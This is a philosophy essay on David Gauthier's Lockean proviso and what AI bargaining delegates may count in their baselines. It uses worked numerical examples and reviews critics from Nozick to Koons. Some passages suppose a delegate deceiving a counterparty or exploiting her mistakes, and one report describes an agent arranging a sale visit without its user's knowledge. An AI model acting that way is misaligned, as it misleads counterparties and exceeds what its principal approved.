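# Gauthier's Lockean proviso as a limit on what AI delegates may bargain from

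## Bargains, baselines and AI delegates

The Lockean proviso limits what people may count as already theirs when they begin to bargain. It is named after the philosopher John Locke, but David Gauthier made it part of bargaining theory. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that a fair bargain cannot start from gains that one side made by worsening the situation of the other. For example, a man who robs his neighbour and then offers to go into business with him may not count the stolen goods as part of what he brings to the bargain.

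Gauthier had human bargainers in mind, but companies now sell AI systems that bargain for their customers. Such a system may do well for bad reasons, such as having misled the other side or having a customer who grew rich by force long before the bargaining began. The proviso may not forbid enough of this, and a bargainer much stronger than everyone else may have no reason to obey it.

### Morality as a bargain

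Gauthier was a contractarian, meaning he held that moral rules get their authority from agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces his branch of the tradition to Thomas Hobbes. Philosophers in this branch start with people who mainly pursue their own interests and ask which rules those people would accept because everyone gains by them. They hope to answer the sceptic who asks why anyone should be moral, without relying on kindness, which the sceptic may lack.

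Gauthier grounds moral rules in self-interest, and his argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two farmers can each help with the other's harvest. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but each does best by taking help and giving none. If both look only to their own advantage, neither helps, and both lose crops they could have saved. Gauthier took cases like this to show that directly pursuing one's own interest often leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. People who see this have a reason to agree on rules against cheating, provided that others follow them too. On his account, morality is the content of that agreement.

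Gauthier's bargainers know what they own and what they can do, and they need not care about one another. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), had instead put his parties behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their talents, wealth and social position, so that nobody could tailor the rules to suit himself. Gauthier's theory therefore assumes less goodwill than Rawls's, but it is more open to abuse, because bargainers can exploit strengths they know they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Rawls's words to describe the danger that, with no limits on the starting point, the outcome may be "to each according to his threat advantage".

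This bargain is hypothetical. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983), a lecture given at Stanford, describes people who choose principles before any social structure exists, so that none of them can exploit a position that society has given them. Actual people then apply those principles to their dealings. Ronald Dworkin and other critics have objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Contractarians answer that the imagined bargain is meant to show what rationality requires of people who can gain from one another, not to bind them as a signed contract would. If they are right, the theory can supply a standard for judging what a particular buyer and seller started from, but it cannot predict what they will settle on.

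### Dividing the gains

A bargaining problem exists wherever parties can do better together than apart and must settle how to share the difference. Describing one requires the range of outcomes the parties could reach together and a baseline, which is what each side is treated as already having when the sharing begins. Gauthier called the baseline the "initial bargaining position". The cooperative surplus is whatever the parties produce together beyond the sum of their baselines. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory of distributive justice partial because it covers only this surplus. Each party keeps whatever it has managed to get into its baseline.

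Gauthier's 1986 rule for sharing was minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most that it could possibly get, which is the whole surplus on top of its own baseline. The claims clash, so somebody has to give way. To measure how far a party gives way, Gauthier compared what it gives up with everything it had at stake:

relative concession = (best possible claim − what the party receives) / (best possible claim − baseline)

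Relative concession runs from 0, for a party that gets its full claim, to 1, for a party that ends at its baseline. The rule selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that, because the parties are equally rational, none can expect another to make a larger relative concession than it would make itself.

Suppose that A and B would each have 30 alone and can produce 100 together, a surplus of 40. Each can claim at most 70, because the other would refuse anything below 30. If they split the 100 evenly, each makes a relative concession of (70 − 50) / (70 − 30), or one half. Any other split raises one party's concession above one half, so the rule gives each of them 50.

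The rule produces equal shares in this example but does not require them. Suppose the law caps what A may receive at 40. A's claim drops to 40, B's is still 70, and the rule now gives A 38 and B 62. A gives up 2 of the 10 it could have gained and B gives up 8 of 40, a fifth in each case. Because the rule compares fractions, applying it does not require judging whether a unit of benefit means more to A than to B. Gauthier also stated the rule as "maximin relative benefit", which makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible. The two versions agree because each party gains whatever fraction of its stake it does not concede.

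In 2013 Gauthier gave up the view of morality as a bargain between people who each maximise their own return. In his later account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the parties are cooperators who look for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. They choose among such outcomes by "maximin proportionate gain", which divides each party's actual gain from cooperating by the most it could have gained and makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. A and B still get 50 each. The revised rule also needs a baseline from which to measure gains.

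### What a prior harm is worth

Now let A do something to B before the talks begin.

| What A does first | Baselines (A, B) | Surplus | Best claims (A, B) | Division (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30, 30 | 40 | 70, 70 | 50, 50 |
| Takes 20 from B | 50, 10 | 40 | 90, 50 | 70, 30 |
| Destroys 20 of B's | 30, 10 | 60 | 90, 70 | 60, 40 |

In every row each side concedes exactly half of its stake, so all three divisions are equally good by the rule's own measure. Yet A gains from both the seizure and the destruction. After the seizure, A ends 20 better off than in the honest case, which is the full amount it seized. The destruction brought A nothing when it happened, but A still ends 10 better off after bargaining, half of what B lost.

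When the parties can divide the joint product freely, A's share under the rule is half of (joint product + A's baseline − B's baseline). A's share therefore rises by half a unit for each unit it adds to its own baseline or takes off B's, and a seizure does both. If some of the seized goods are spoiled, the seizure can raise A's share by more than the remaining goods are worth. Suppose A takes 20 from B and spoils half of it, leaving goods worth 10. The baselines are then 40 and 10, and A ends with 65, which is 15 more than it would have received without the theft.

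The third row depends on the joint product staying at 100. If B would have put the lost 20 into the joint work, the two can now produce only 80, which they divide 50 and 30, and A gains nothing from the harm. A benefits from destruction when it reduces what B could do without A but not what B can do with A, as when A frightens away B's only other customer.

Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, makes the general point that an unfair starting position is likely to make the outcome of bargaining unfair. Gauthier accepted this. He wrote in 1986, "Fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position", and he spends much of the book trying to say what such a position would be.

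Gauthier rejected two rival baselines. The economist James Buchanan started from the natural distribution, the holdings that result when people prey on and defend against each other without any agreement. That would let A keep the 20 in the second row. The game theorist John Harsanyi started from the threat point, the outcome if each side carried out its most effective threat. Assuming B has no comparable threat, that would reward A for being able to do the damage in the third row, even if A never did it. Under the proviso, A and B divide the 100 from 30 and 30, whatever A has done in the meantime.

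### AI delegates

An AI delegate is an AI system that bargains and closes deals for a person or organisation, its principal. The other side, the counterparty, may be a human being or another principal with its own delegate. A delegate makes offers, answers the ones it receives, and can commit its principal, so a chatbot that only suggests a price to its user is not a delegate.

Such systems reached ordinary consumers in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that can fill in forms for users, "negotiate on their behalf" and get them better results in tasks such as selling a car or lowering a bill. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, and Meta says it asks before sending an email or making a purchase. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) reported a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and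 $100 a month. Businesses were already using such agents in July, when PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) described agents negotiating supplier contracts and companies still working out how much authority to give them.

Principals do not always know how much authority they have given. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, was away from home in late September when a buyer came to his building for a keyboard. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing message setting on Facebook Marketplace had let Muse arrange the visit without his knowledge. Robb had expected to be asked for approval again. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

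AI agents still do very little trade. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. That is about 0.05 per cent, and it covers only purchases through Stripe, whether or not the agents bargained. Delegates have also bargained with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents struck 186 deals for 69 of the company's employees with no human sign-off.

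Gauthier gave every bargainer a delegate. In the Stanford lecture, he said that each person is in effect "represented at the bargaining table by an ideally rational ...", so differences in bargaining skill never arise. Lehning found it strange that the theory treats the unequal talents people bring to the table as fundamental, yet makes everyone equal in one talent, bargaining. He thought the assumption was an ad hoc device to save the fairness of the procedure. Gauthier also assumed that the parties know one another's true preferences, which leaves no room for bluffing.

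An AI delegate is a representative in the literal sense, and Gauthier's assumptions of equal bargaining skill and full information don't hold for it. One principal may have a much better model than the other, or a delegate that has read ten thousand similar negotiations, and the counterparty may have no idea what the principal would accept. In Gauthier's imagined bargain, those two assumptions ruled out a good deal of advantage-taking before the proviso applied. Between actual delegates, the proviso has to prevent more of it, if it can.

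### Manipulation, better information and earlier coercion

A delegate's principal may get a good result because of manipulation, better information or earlier coercion. The same A and B can illustrate each.

The first case is manipulation. B would have 30 without a deal, but A's delegate uses false statements or pressure to persuade B that the figure is only 10. B then bargains as if from 10 and accepts 40. A could have reached the same division by destroying 20 of B's goods, but here the goods are intact.

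A delegate with better information can gain at B's expense without saying anything false. Suppose B believes that A could make 50 alone, when the true figure is 30. A's delegate notices the mistake and does not correct it. B calculates from baselines of 50 and 30 and again settles for 40, losing as much as in the case of manipulation.

Earlier coercion may involve no misconduct by the delegate. The principal took the 20 from B years ago, or inherited it from someone who did, and the delegate learns only that its principal owns 50 and B owns 10. The delegate can disclose everything it knows, bargain courteously, apply minimax relative concession exactly, and still obtain 70 for its principal.

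## What the proviso forbids

### From Locke to Gauthier

Locke wanted to explain how anyone could come to own part of a world that he believed God had given to everybody in common. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people own their bodies and their labour, so a man who clears a field mixes something of his own with the land and makes the land his. Saar (2021), in *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights*, finds three conditions in this account. The man must mix his labour with the thing, use it without letting it spoil, and leave "enough, and as good" for others. Locke compared a man who leaves enough for others to someone drinking from a river, who leaves a whole river for the next person however much he drinks.

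The original proviso requires anyone who takes an unowned thing to leave enough and as good for others. Taken literally, it prevents anyone from owning scarce things, because whoever fences off a field where land is short leaves less for everybody else. Robert Nozick, who coined the name "Lockean proviso" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), looked to its purpose instead and read it as allowing a person to take an unowned thing as long as nobody else ends up worse off. A farmer could then fence off the last good field if private farming benefited the neighbours by at least as much as they lost.

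Locke and Nozick used the proviso to limit how people acquire property, but Gauthier applied it to everything prospective partners do to one another before they reach an agreement. He also weakened it, because he thought Nozick's version was too strict for this wider purpose. He did not think people who take no interest in each other's welfare are rationally required to suffer harm themselves when that is the only way to avoid harming someone else.

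Locke and Nozick, as Saar points out, used the proviso to restrict property rights that they had justified on other grounds, whereas Gauthier used it to derive the rights themselves. These include each person's right to his own body, which was Locke's starting point.

### Two formulations

On page 203 of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier writes that the proviso "prohibits worsening the situation of others", except when people could not otherwise avoid becoming worse off themselves. On page 205, he says it "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". The two wordings forbid different acts, although Gauthier offers the second as a convenient way of putting the same idea.

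Suppose A carelessly lets a fire spread to B's shed. A could have put it out without loss to himself, and he gains nothing from the damage. The wording on page 203 forbids this because A did not need to harm B to protect himself, but the wording on page 205 allows it because A is no better off.

In other cases the later wording is stricter. Suppose a flood is about to ruin A's grain, and A saves it by taking B's boat, so B loses a week's fishing. Read literally, the wording on page 203 permits this, since A would otherwise lose the grain. The wording on page 205 forbids it, because A has gained from B's presence and left B worse off. Without B, there would have been no boat and A would have lost the grain. A longer version on page 205, which Lehning quotes, removes the conflict over the boat by limiting the exception to losses that A would suffer "through interaction with that person". The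 exception then doesn't cover A, whose loss would have come from the flood.

In *Providing for Rights* (1988), Hubin and Lambeth consider the ban on "bettering one's situation" perhaps the clearest statement of what Gauthier meant. It also fits his own examples best.

### The test

Gauthier decides who is better or worse off by the absence test, which compares how people fare with how they would have fared had the other party been absent. He measures this by utility, meaning how far an outcome satisfies a person's own preferences. A's act breaches the proviso when three things are true:

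1. A is better off than A would have been without B: u_A(act) > u_A(B absent).
2. B is worse off than B would have been without A: u_B(act) < u_B(A absent).
3. A's gain comes about through B's loss.

Each comparison is with how one person would have fared in the other's absence. Hubin and Lambeth note that it would make no sense to ask how A would have fared in A's own absence.

The third condition matters when two people affect each other in unrelated ways. Suppose B's dogs keep wolves away from A's sheep, while smoke from A's kiln ruins B's fruit. B's presence makes A better off, and A's presence makes B worse off. But A does not gain by ruining the fruit, so the smoke does not breach the proviso.

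| | B is worse off than without A | B is no worse off than without A |
|---|---|---|
| A is better off than without B | Forbidden, if A's gain comes through B's loss: A seizes B's harvest | Allowed: A and B trade |
| A is no better off than without B | Allowed: A and B run rival shops, and each would sell more if the other closed | Allowed: A and B farm far apart and never meet |

The proviso therefore does not forbid ordinary competition. A shopkeeper who wins customers from a rival makes the rival worse off, but would have had at least as many customers if the rival had never opened.

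The test also gives an awkward result for the earlier A and B, who each have 30 alone. A breaches the proviso by taking 20 from B. But if A destroys 20 of B's goods, A still has 30 and so has not breached the proviso at that moment, even though the destruction will benefit A if the two later bargain from what they have left.

### Worsening and failing to better

The proviso forbids making people worse off but doesn't require anyone to make them better off. If A walks past B's burning barn and does nothing, A doesn't violate the proviso, because B is in the same position as if A had never existed. Gauthier illustrates the point with sixteen Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island. Each man is strong or weak, clever or stupid, and energetic or lazy, and each island is rich or poor, so the sixteen cover every combination. Some live far better than others, but Gauthier holds that if each provides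 for himself, the outcome "could not be unjustified".

The same reasoning permits a refusal to deal. A seller who will not lower the price, even for a buyer who badly needs the goods, leaves the buyer no worse off than if the seller did not exist. Gauthier saw the proviso's narrowness as a merit. He called it the weakest constraint that could make interaction mutually advantageous and the strongest that left people free to pursue their own interests.

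Under Gauthier's exception for self-protection, someone who must worsen another's situation to avoid worsening his own must keep the other's loss as small as possible. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, reports this rule from page 206. Suppose A and B meet with their carts on a narrow mountain road, and A can save a wheel worth 1 by forcing B's cart, worth 20, over the edge. If A could save the wheel by doing only 15 of damage, he would have to choose that, but he would not have to give up the wheel.

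Hubin and Lambeth object that this lets people do any amount of harm to others to spare themselves a trivial loss. They think an adequate proviso would require some proportion between the harm and the loss avoided, though they do not formulate the rule. Gauthier would have trouble supplying one, because saying that a loss of 20 to B is too much to impose to spare A a loss of 1 requires comparing their utilities. He designed his rule for dividing the surplus to avoid such comparisons.

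### Cases where the proviso forbids too much

In another of Hubin and Lambeth's examples, a man injures someone and flees, and the victim hires a bounty hunter, who brings him back for punishment. The hunter is better off than he would have been without the fugitive, because the fee exceeds his costs. The fugitive is worse off, because nobody else would have found him. The hunter earns the fee by catching him, so all three conditions hold, yet the hunter seems to have done nothing wrong. Punishment can breach the proviso in the same way if the punisher gains a reputation that deters future attackers.

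Hubin and Lambeth suggest treating the proviso as part of an ideal theory, which describes what justice requires if everybody complies with it. In such a world nobody inflicts the original injury, so there is no fugitive and no fee. They assume Gauthier intended this, and it suits his purpose of finding the baseline from which people would bargain if nobody had ever taken advantage of anyone. But the proviso then no longer covers how people may respond to wrongs that have already happened. Someone who used it to judge a debt collector's earnings, for example, would need a separate account of legitimate enforcement.

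Their example of two farmers concerns the baseline more directly. Old McDonald farms well, and Young McDougal, who moves into the same valley, farms badly. Each man would most like to be the better of two farmers, then to have the valley to himself, and would least like to be the worse of the two. By farming as well as he can, McDonald gains from McDougal's presence and makes McDougal worse off than he would be alone. McDonald has therefore breached the proviso and must compensate McDougal or work less hard. Either remedy gives McDougal an undeserved advantage in any later bargain.

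Gauthier could reply that he meant the proviso to apply only among people who take no interest in how others fare. Hubin and Lambeth answer that real people do take such an interest, partly because being richer or stronger than others helps them get what they want. This answer doesn't support the example, because a farmer who cared about his rank only for the sake of his income would rather have no rival, and so would be no better off beating one than having none. McDonald breaches the proviso only because he enjoys beating a rival more than he would enjoy having none. Companies seldom have that preference, so the problem will seldom arise when they are the principals.

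### From the proviso to rights

Gauthier turns the ban into a set of rights with a two-part test, which Saar sets out as a general method. A has a right to do something if A would not breach the proviso by doing it and someone else would breach the proviso by interfering.

Gauthier starts with people's own powers (their physical and mental abilities). If B were absent, A could still use his own powers but not B's. A therefore takes no advantage of B by using his own, but forcing B to work for him would make A better off and B worse off. Gauthier concludes that each person has an exclusive right to his or her own powers. His argument assumes that using another person's powers interferes with that person's own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth dispute this assumption with the case of a doctor who exploits people while they sleep.

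Gauthier next considers what people produce. Suppose A plants a field, intending to eat the crop. He may plant it even if B would otherwise have farmed the field, because his benefit does not depend on B. If B then takes the crop, B gains from A's labour and leaves A without the food. A therefore has a right in the fruits of his labour, but this right is weaker than ownership. B may take the crop without A's consent if B pays full compensation, enough to leave A with no net loss. B need not pay market compensation, the price A could have got in a voluntary sale.

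The difference can be large. Suppose the crop is worth 10 to A, counting both his effort and the use he planned for it, and 18 to B. In a market, A might hold out for 14. At this stage B can take the crop, pay A 10 and keep the whole gain of 8.

Exclusive property, which requires others to pay the owner's price, comes last. Gauthier imagines several families who use an island in common until Eve, the head of one family, asks for a piece of land of her own. If she can count on keeping it, she can plan ahead and farm it intensively. She may then need so little land that the others do better on the rest, especially if they can trade with her. Her claim makes nobody worse off. Anyone who returned her land to common use would destroy these benefits at other people's expense. Gauthier concludes that Eve has a right to exclude the others.

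People come to the bargain with rights to their own persons, to the fruits of their labour, and to property whose exclusive possession benefits everyone. Gauthier states that these rights are the starting point of agreement, not its result. Lehning finds this odd in a theory of morals by agreement, and suggests that the parties should agree on their rights before bargaining over the surplus.

### Liberties without rights

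Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument but denies that it yields property. Suppose A farms the fertile field, and B, who would have farmed it if A had not been there, has to farm stony ground. B may take enough of A's crop to make up the difference and need not pay for it, because she is only recovering what she would have had without A. If A is a bad farmer, this could be the whole crop. Torek also imagines a neighbour who is allergic to corn, seizes the farmer's corn and burns it on her own land for the minerals. This leaves her no better off than if she had farmed the richer soil from the beginning.

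Eve's claim to her land faces a different difficulty, because "exclusive use" has two meanings. It may mean that the others have a moral duty to keep off. Torek argues that Gauthier is then asking whether the existence of a duty breaches the proviso, which makes no sense, because only actions can breach it. It may instead mean that the others actually keep off. Here Torek introduces a man named Proudhon, who takes some of Eve's produce and pays full compensation, so she is no worse off. The other islanders may lose some of the benefits of her farming, but Proudhon does not gain through their loss. He has not breached the proviso, so Eve has no right to exclude him.

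Torek concludes that the proviso leaves people with wide liberties to use things and few rights to stop others from using them. People may compete for the same field, and if they eventually leave each other's crops alone, they do so out of prudence and not because morality requires it.

This weakens the proviso as a way of fixing baselines. Suppose two farmers can reach only one field, which yields 40. Either would have 40 if the other were absent, but they cannot both have it. Neither takes advantage of the other by farming the field, and neither has a right to keep the other off. Torek allows that a bargaining position remains after his criticisms, though it differs from Gauthier's. How much of the 40 each farmer starts with still has to be decided. For AI delegates, property law usually settles who owns what, so the law rather than the proviso supplies that part of the baseline.

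### The upstream polluter

In Gauthier's best-known test case, A and B fish in the same river. A lives upstream and throws his waste into the water, which kills many of the fish that B would have caught. A would do the same if nobody lived downstream, and he gains nothing from B, so Gauthier holds that A does not breach the proviso.

Nozick would have required A to compensate B. Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, points out that on Gauthier's reasoning A would have done no moral wrong even if poisoning the river had inadvertently killed B. Gauthier accepted this result because he wanted to prevent people from taking advantage of one another, which is a narrower aim than preventing harm. Many readers will take the result as proof that the proviso is too weak.

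But A's freedom to pollute ends once the two intend to trade. As Torek explains, Gauthier argues on pages 211 to 214 that the pollution then puts A in a better position as a seller, because B has fewer fish of her own and wants more of his. A now gains through B's loss, so he must compensate her for it in full. On page 223, Gauthier says that A has no right to pollute. A must pay for the damage or, if it costs less, dispose of the waste another way at his own expense.

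The pollution affects a bargain over a joint product in the same way as A's destruction of B's goods. Suppose it lowers B's baseline from 30 to 10, while A's baseline stays at 30 and the joint product at 100. A then receives 60 instead of 50. In both cases the extra 10 is a barred gain, meaning one that the proviso keeps out of the baseline. Polluting broke no rule while A and B were strangers, but it becomes a way for A to take advantage of B once they bargain.

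After we restore B's baseline to 30, A's baseline must still reflect any cost of clean disposal. Suppose A could cart the waste away for 5. He must then do so, since paying B would cost 20. The baselines become 25 for A and 30 for B, and the division is 47.5 for A and 52.5 for B.

A now starts below the 30 he would have had if B did not exist. This conflicts with Gauthier's own summary of the proviso, quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), that nobody should start the bargain worse off than they would be with no interaction. On this river, either A or B must start worse off, because B starts at 10 if A goes on polluting and A starts at 25 if he carts the waste away. Gauthier's rule on compensation places the loss on the person who causes it.

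That rule also weakens the objection about proportion. While A and B have no dealings, A can argue that carting the waste away would leave him with 25 instead of 30, so he may impose a loss of 20 on B to save himself 5. Once they cooperate, he ends with 47.5 even after paying for the carting, so he no longer needs to harm B to avoid being worse off because of her.

Gauthier's argument about trade concerns waste still going into the river. It does not clearly cover fish that A killed years earlier, when neither expected to deal with the other. His summary would cover those losses, since it compares B's starting position with what B would have had without any interaction and does not mention what A intended at the time.

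### Before the bargain and during it

Gauthier built the proviso to limit the baseline, meaning what each side counts as already its own when bargaining begins, rather than what the two sides do to each other while they bargain. He intended it as an alternative to Buchanan's and Harsanyi's starting points. *24. Morals by Agreement* quotes his summary, which says that the proviso "constrains the base from which each person's stake in agreement" is measured.

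That post suggests Gauthier may have confined the ban to the time before a cooperative society exists because he assumed that people who make voluntary agreements and keep them are already refraining from coercion. His theory also had little need for a separate rule about conduct during bargaining, because he assumed the parties were equally skilled and fully informed, which left little room for misconduct.

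Some acts during a negotiation still change the baseline. If A's delegate frightens away B's only other buyer during the talks, it lowers what B could have had without a deal, just as it would have before the talks began. The proviso bars the resulting gain in either case. Theft during the talks likewise violates rights B held before they began.

The proviso does not forbid all deception in bargaining. In the earlier case of manipulation, A's delegate lies and B accepts 40 instead of 50. B still has 10 more than the 30 she would have had if A had never existed, so the second condition for a breach is not met. The delegate would breach the proviso if its lies left B with 25. According to *24. Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier held that members of a cooperative society have a right not to be deceived into doing what they would not do voluntarily. The absence test does not establish that right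 when the deceived party still gains. B can object to the 40 only by comparing it with the 50 that an honest bargain would have given her, but the proviso compares it only with the 30.

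## Why a rational bargainer would accept the proviso, and whether a much stronger one would

A ends up with less if he obeys the proviso. Suppose he took 20 from B before the talks. He ends with 70 if the stolen goods count as his and 50 if they don't. Gauthier's bargainers look after their own interests, so A needs a selfish reason to settle for 50. Gauthier answers that A wants an agreement B will keep, and B has no reason to keep one that rewards the theft.

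### The baselines Gauthier rejected

Buchanan was willing to let bargaining start from whatever distribution force produces. In his example, as Torek describes it, there are two people and one scarce good, and a fixed amount of it falls from the sky on each of them. Each can spend effort on taking the other's share and guarding his own. Eventually neither gains by spending more on attack or defence, and what they hold at that point is the natural distribution. Both would do better to stop fighting, but if they bargain from the natural distribution, the weaker fighter has to give the stronger one something to stop.

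Suppose A and B each receive 40 units of goods and then fight over them. A ends up with 45 and B with 15, and they use up the other 20 on attack and defence. A treaty saves that 20, and minimax relative concession divides it equally, so A gets 55 and B gets 25. B therefore gives A 15 of the 40 she received, for as long as the treaty lasts.

Gauthier doubts that B would keep paying A. Only the threat of renewed fighting gives her a reason to keep the treaty, and Gauthier calls this threat unreal because a return to the natural distribution would benefit nobody. Paying would also reward A for predation he has given up, and it would encourage others to prey on B before offering her a treaty of their own.

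With these figures, however, A has a reply. If B stops paying, he has 45 if he goes back to fighting but only the 40 that fell on him if he leaves her alone. Both prefer the treaty to fighting, but A prefers fighting to peace without payment. The threat is unreal only if fighting would leave A with less than 40, or if he has lost the means to fight.

Torek accepts that rational people would refuse to bargain from a coercive starting point, but he denies it follows that each would keep what fell on him. If B had not existed, her share would have landed on the ground and A would have found it, so by the absence test, A gains nothing from B by taking it.

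The threat point differs from the natural distribution because it includes harm that nobody would do for its own sake. Suppose A could burn B's store at a loss of 5 to himself. He gains nothing by burning it, so it plays no part in the natural distribution, but it lowers B's threat point. Gauthier attributes this baseline to Harsanyi, while Torek credits the mathematician John Nash. Gauthier argues that a rational A would not carry out the threat if the talks failed, so B need not concede anything to avoid it. This conflicts with the rest of his theory, in which people can commit themselves to keeping promises that have come to be against their interest. Such people can presumably also commit themselves to carrying out threats that are against their interest. Gauthier's better argument is that threats are wasteful. If both sides can make them, both may end up poorer, so each has some reason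 to give them up if the other does.

### Masters and slaves

Gauthier also makes his case with a story about masters and slaves who agree to end coercion. Suppose a master and a slave could each have 30 alone and can produce 100 together. The master forces the slave to cooperate. Guards and chains use up 20, the master keeps 70, and the slave gets 10. The master then proposes to dismiss the guards if the slave will serve willingly. They split the 20 this saves equally, so the master has 80 and the slave 20. Both are better off, and minimax relative concession selects this division if the bargain starts from the natural distribution.

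Once the guards go home, the former slave can have 30 by working alone or 20 by staying. She agreed to serve in order to end the beatings, and now that they have ended she has no reason to go on serving. A bargain from baselines of 30 each would not collapse this way, because it would give her 50 and she would lose by leaving.

The story depends on the master being unable to bring the guards back. If he could recall them the next morning, the slave would be choosing between 20 and 10, and she would stay. A master who foresees her departure also has a reason not to dismiss the guards, since he gets 70 by force and would get only 50 in a fair bargain. Gauthier explains well why willing cooperation needs fair terms, but this master does not need the slave to cooperate willingly.

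### Keeping only fair agreements

Gauthier's argument for the proviso has five steps:

1. People can gain more by cooperating than by each pursuing a separate advantage.
2. They can cooperate only with people who keep agreements even when breaking them would pay.
3. Someone who will keep any profitable agreement, however unfair, invites unfair offers. Rational people therefore keep only fair ones.
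4. An agreement is unfair if one side's baseline includes gains it made by worsening the other's situation.
5. Anyone who wants rational partners must therefore leave those gains out of the baseline, as the proviso requires.

The second step has to answer Hobbes's Fool, who makes agreements and breaks them whenever that benefits him. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) explains that Hobbes relied on a sovereign to punish the Fool, whereas Gauthier wanted to show that the Fool reasons badly. Gauthier calls the Fool a "straightforward maximiser" and contrasts him with a "constrained maximiser", who keeps agreements when enough other people do. The Fool loses partners because, Gauthier assumes, people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which kind of person they are dealing with.

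How many he loses depends on how well people read each other. Suppose each side scores 2 if both keep an agreement and 1 if they make none, while a cheat scores 3 and his victim 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a cheat deceives one of them. A constrained maximiser can expect 1 + rp − (1 − r)q, and a straightforward maximiser can expect 1 + 2rq. Keeping agreements pays better when

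p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population keeps agreements, two constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to cooperate as a cheat is to deceive one of them. If only a tenth keeps agreements, that ratio must be more than eleven to one.

Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier says little about how people would exclude the cheats they recognise. An athlete who suspects one rival of taking steroids cannot take steroids against that rival alone, and nobody can easily keep a tax evader off the roads. Excluding cheats effectively might cost as much as Hobbes's police.

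The third step introduces narrow compliance, the disposition to keep only fair agreements. Gauthier contrasts it with broad compliance, the disposition to keep any agreement that leaves one better off than having none. Suppose B could get 30 on her own and A knows she is broadly compliant. He can offer her 31 of the 100 they could get together and keep 69. If she is narrowly compliant and he knows it, he has to offer 50 or go without her help.

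Uzan-Milofsky finds the later steps of Gauthier's argument circular. Gauthier argues that the upstream polluter should respect the proviso because a general practice of imposing costs on others would not satisfy minimax relative concession. But nobody can apply that rule without a baseline, which the proviso is supposed to supply. She also objects that Gauthier tells the polluter what everyone gains from a practice of cooperation, when the polluter wants to know what he himself will gain by stopping.

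### Is narrow compliance rational?

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman attacked the third step. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) restates their objection as a free-rider problem. Narrowly compliant people discourage unfair offers by refusing them, and everybody benefits. But a person who refuses loses a profitable deal, and one person's refusals hardly affect how many unfair offers people make. Each person therefore does best to accept unfair deals and leave the refusing to others. If everybody does this, nobody deters unfair offers.

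Koons proposes a stricter disposition, which he calls recursively narrow compliance. People who have it refuse unfair deals and also refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it, so someone who accepts unfair offers loses fair partners. He illustrates the change with a three-player game in which "unjust" players cooperate only if they get more than a fair share. He stipulates the scores, which show what one player gets by being narrowly or broadly compliant, before and after his amendment.

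| The other two players | Narrow, before | Broad, before | Narrow, after | Broad, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unjust | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One unjust, one narrow | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both narrow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both broad | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Before the amendment, broad compliance never does worse than narrow compliance and sometimes does better. After it, a player whose two partners are narrowly compliant loses everything by switching to broad compliance, so a narrowly compliant society can last. But such a society would be hard to start, because the first person to become narrowly compliant among broadly compliant people gets 0 instead of 5 (bottom row).

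The philosopher Peter Danielson had proposed a milder version, which he called reciprocal cooperation. As Koons describes it, reciprocal cooperators shun people who accept unfair deals, but they will deal with someone who refuses such deals and does not shun others for accepting them. Koons thinks this brings back free riding, because people can now rely on others to do the shunning. Some would do so, then accept unfair deals themselves, and the deterrent would disappear again.

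Danielson also applied Gauthier's theory to artificial agents. In *Artificial Morality* (1992) he wrote simple programs that played prisoner's dilemmas and could examine one another's decision rules before choosing. The most successful kind cooperated only when that was necessary to get the other program's cooperation, and it exploited programs that cooperated with everyone. Because the programs could read each other's rules, the difficulty about translucency does not arise, but a company that bargains through an AI delegate has little reason to let its counterparties read the delegate's instructions. Danielson's players also began with the same options and payoffs, so his games test whether agents will keep agreements and do not address what each side brings to the bargain.

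### Fair by whose baseline?

Recursively narrow compliance would stabilise almost any idea of fairness that everybody shared. A society that measured shares from the natural distribution could shun dissenters just as effectively as one that followed the proviso. Koons therefore treats the choice of a standard as a coordination problem. Each side prefers the standard that favours it, but both lose if they insist on different ones. He expects people to settle on whatever standard stands out, which is often the one their society already uses, however arbitrary it looks from outside.

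He considers an argument that the proviso should stand out because it discourages waste. Suppose two people each get 3 if neither preys on the other. If they bargain from a baseline that ignores the results of predation, preying gains nothing and leaves both with 2. If they bargain from the natural distribution, someone who preys on a peaceful partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with 1. Each then has a reason to prey, and both end up with 2. Rational people would therefore prefer the baseline that makes predation pointless.

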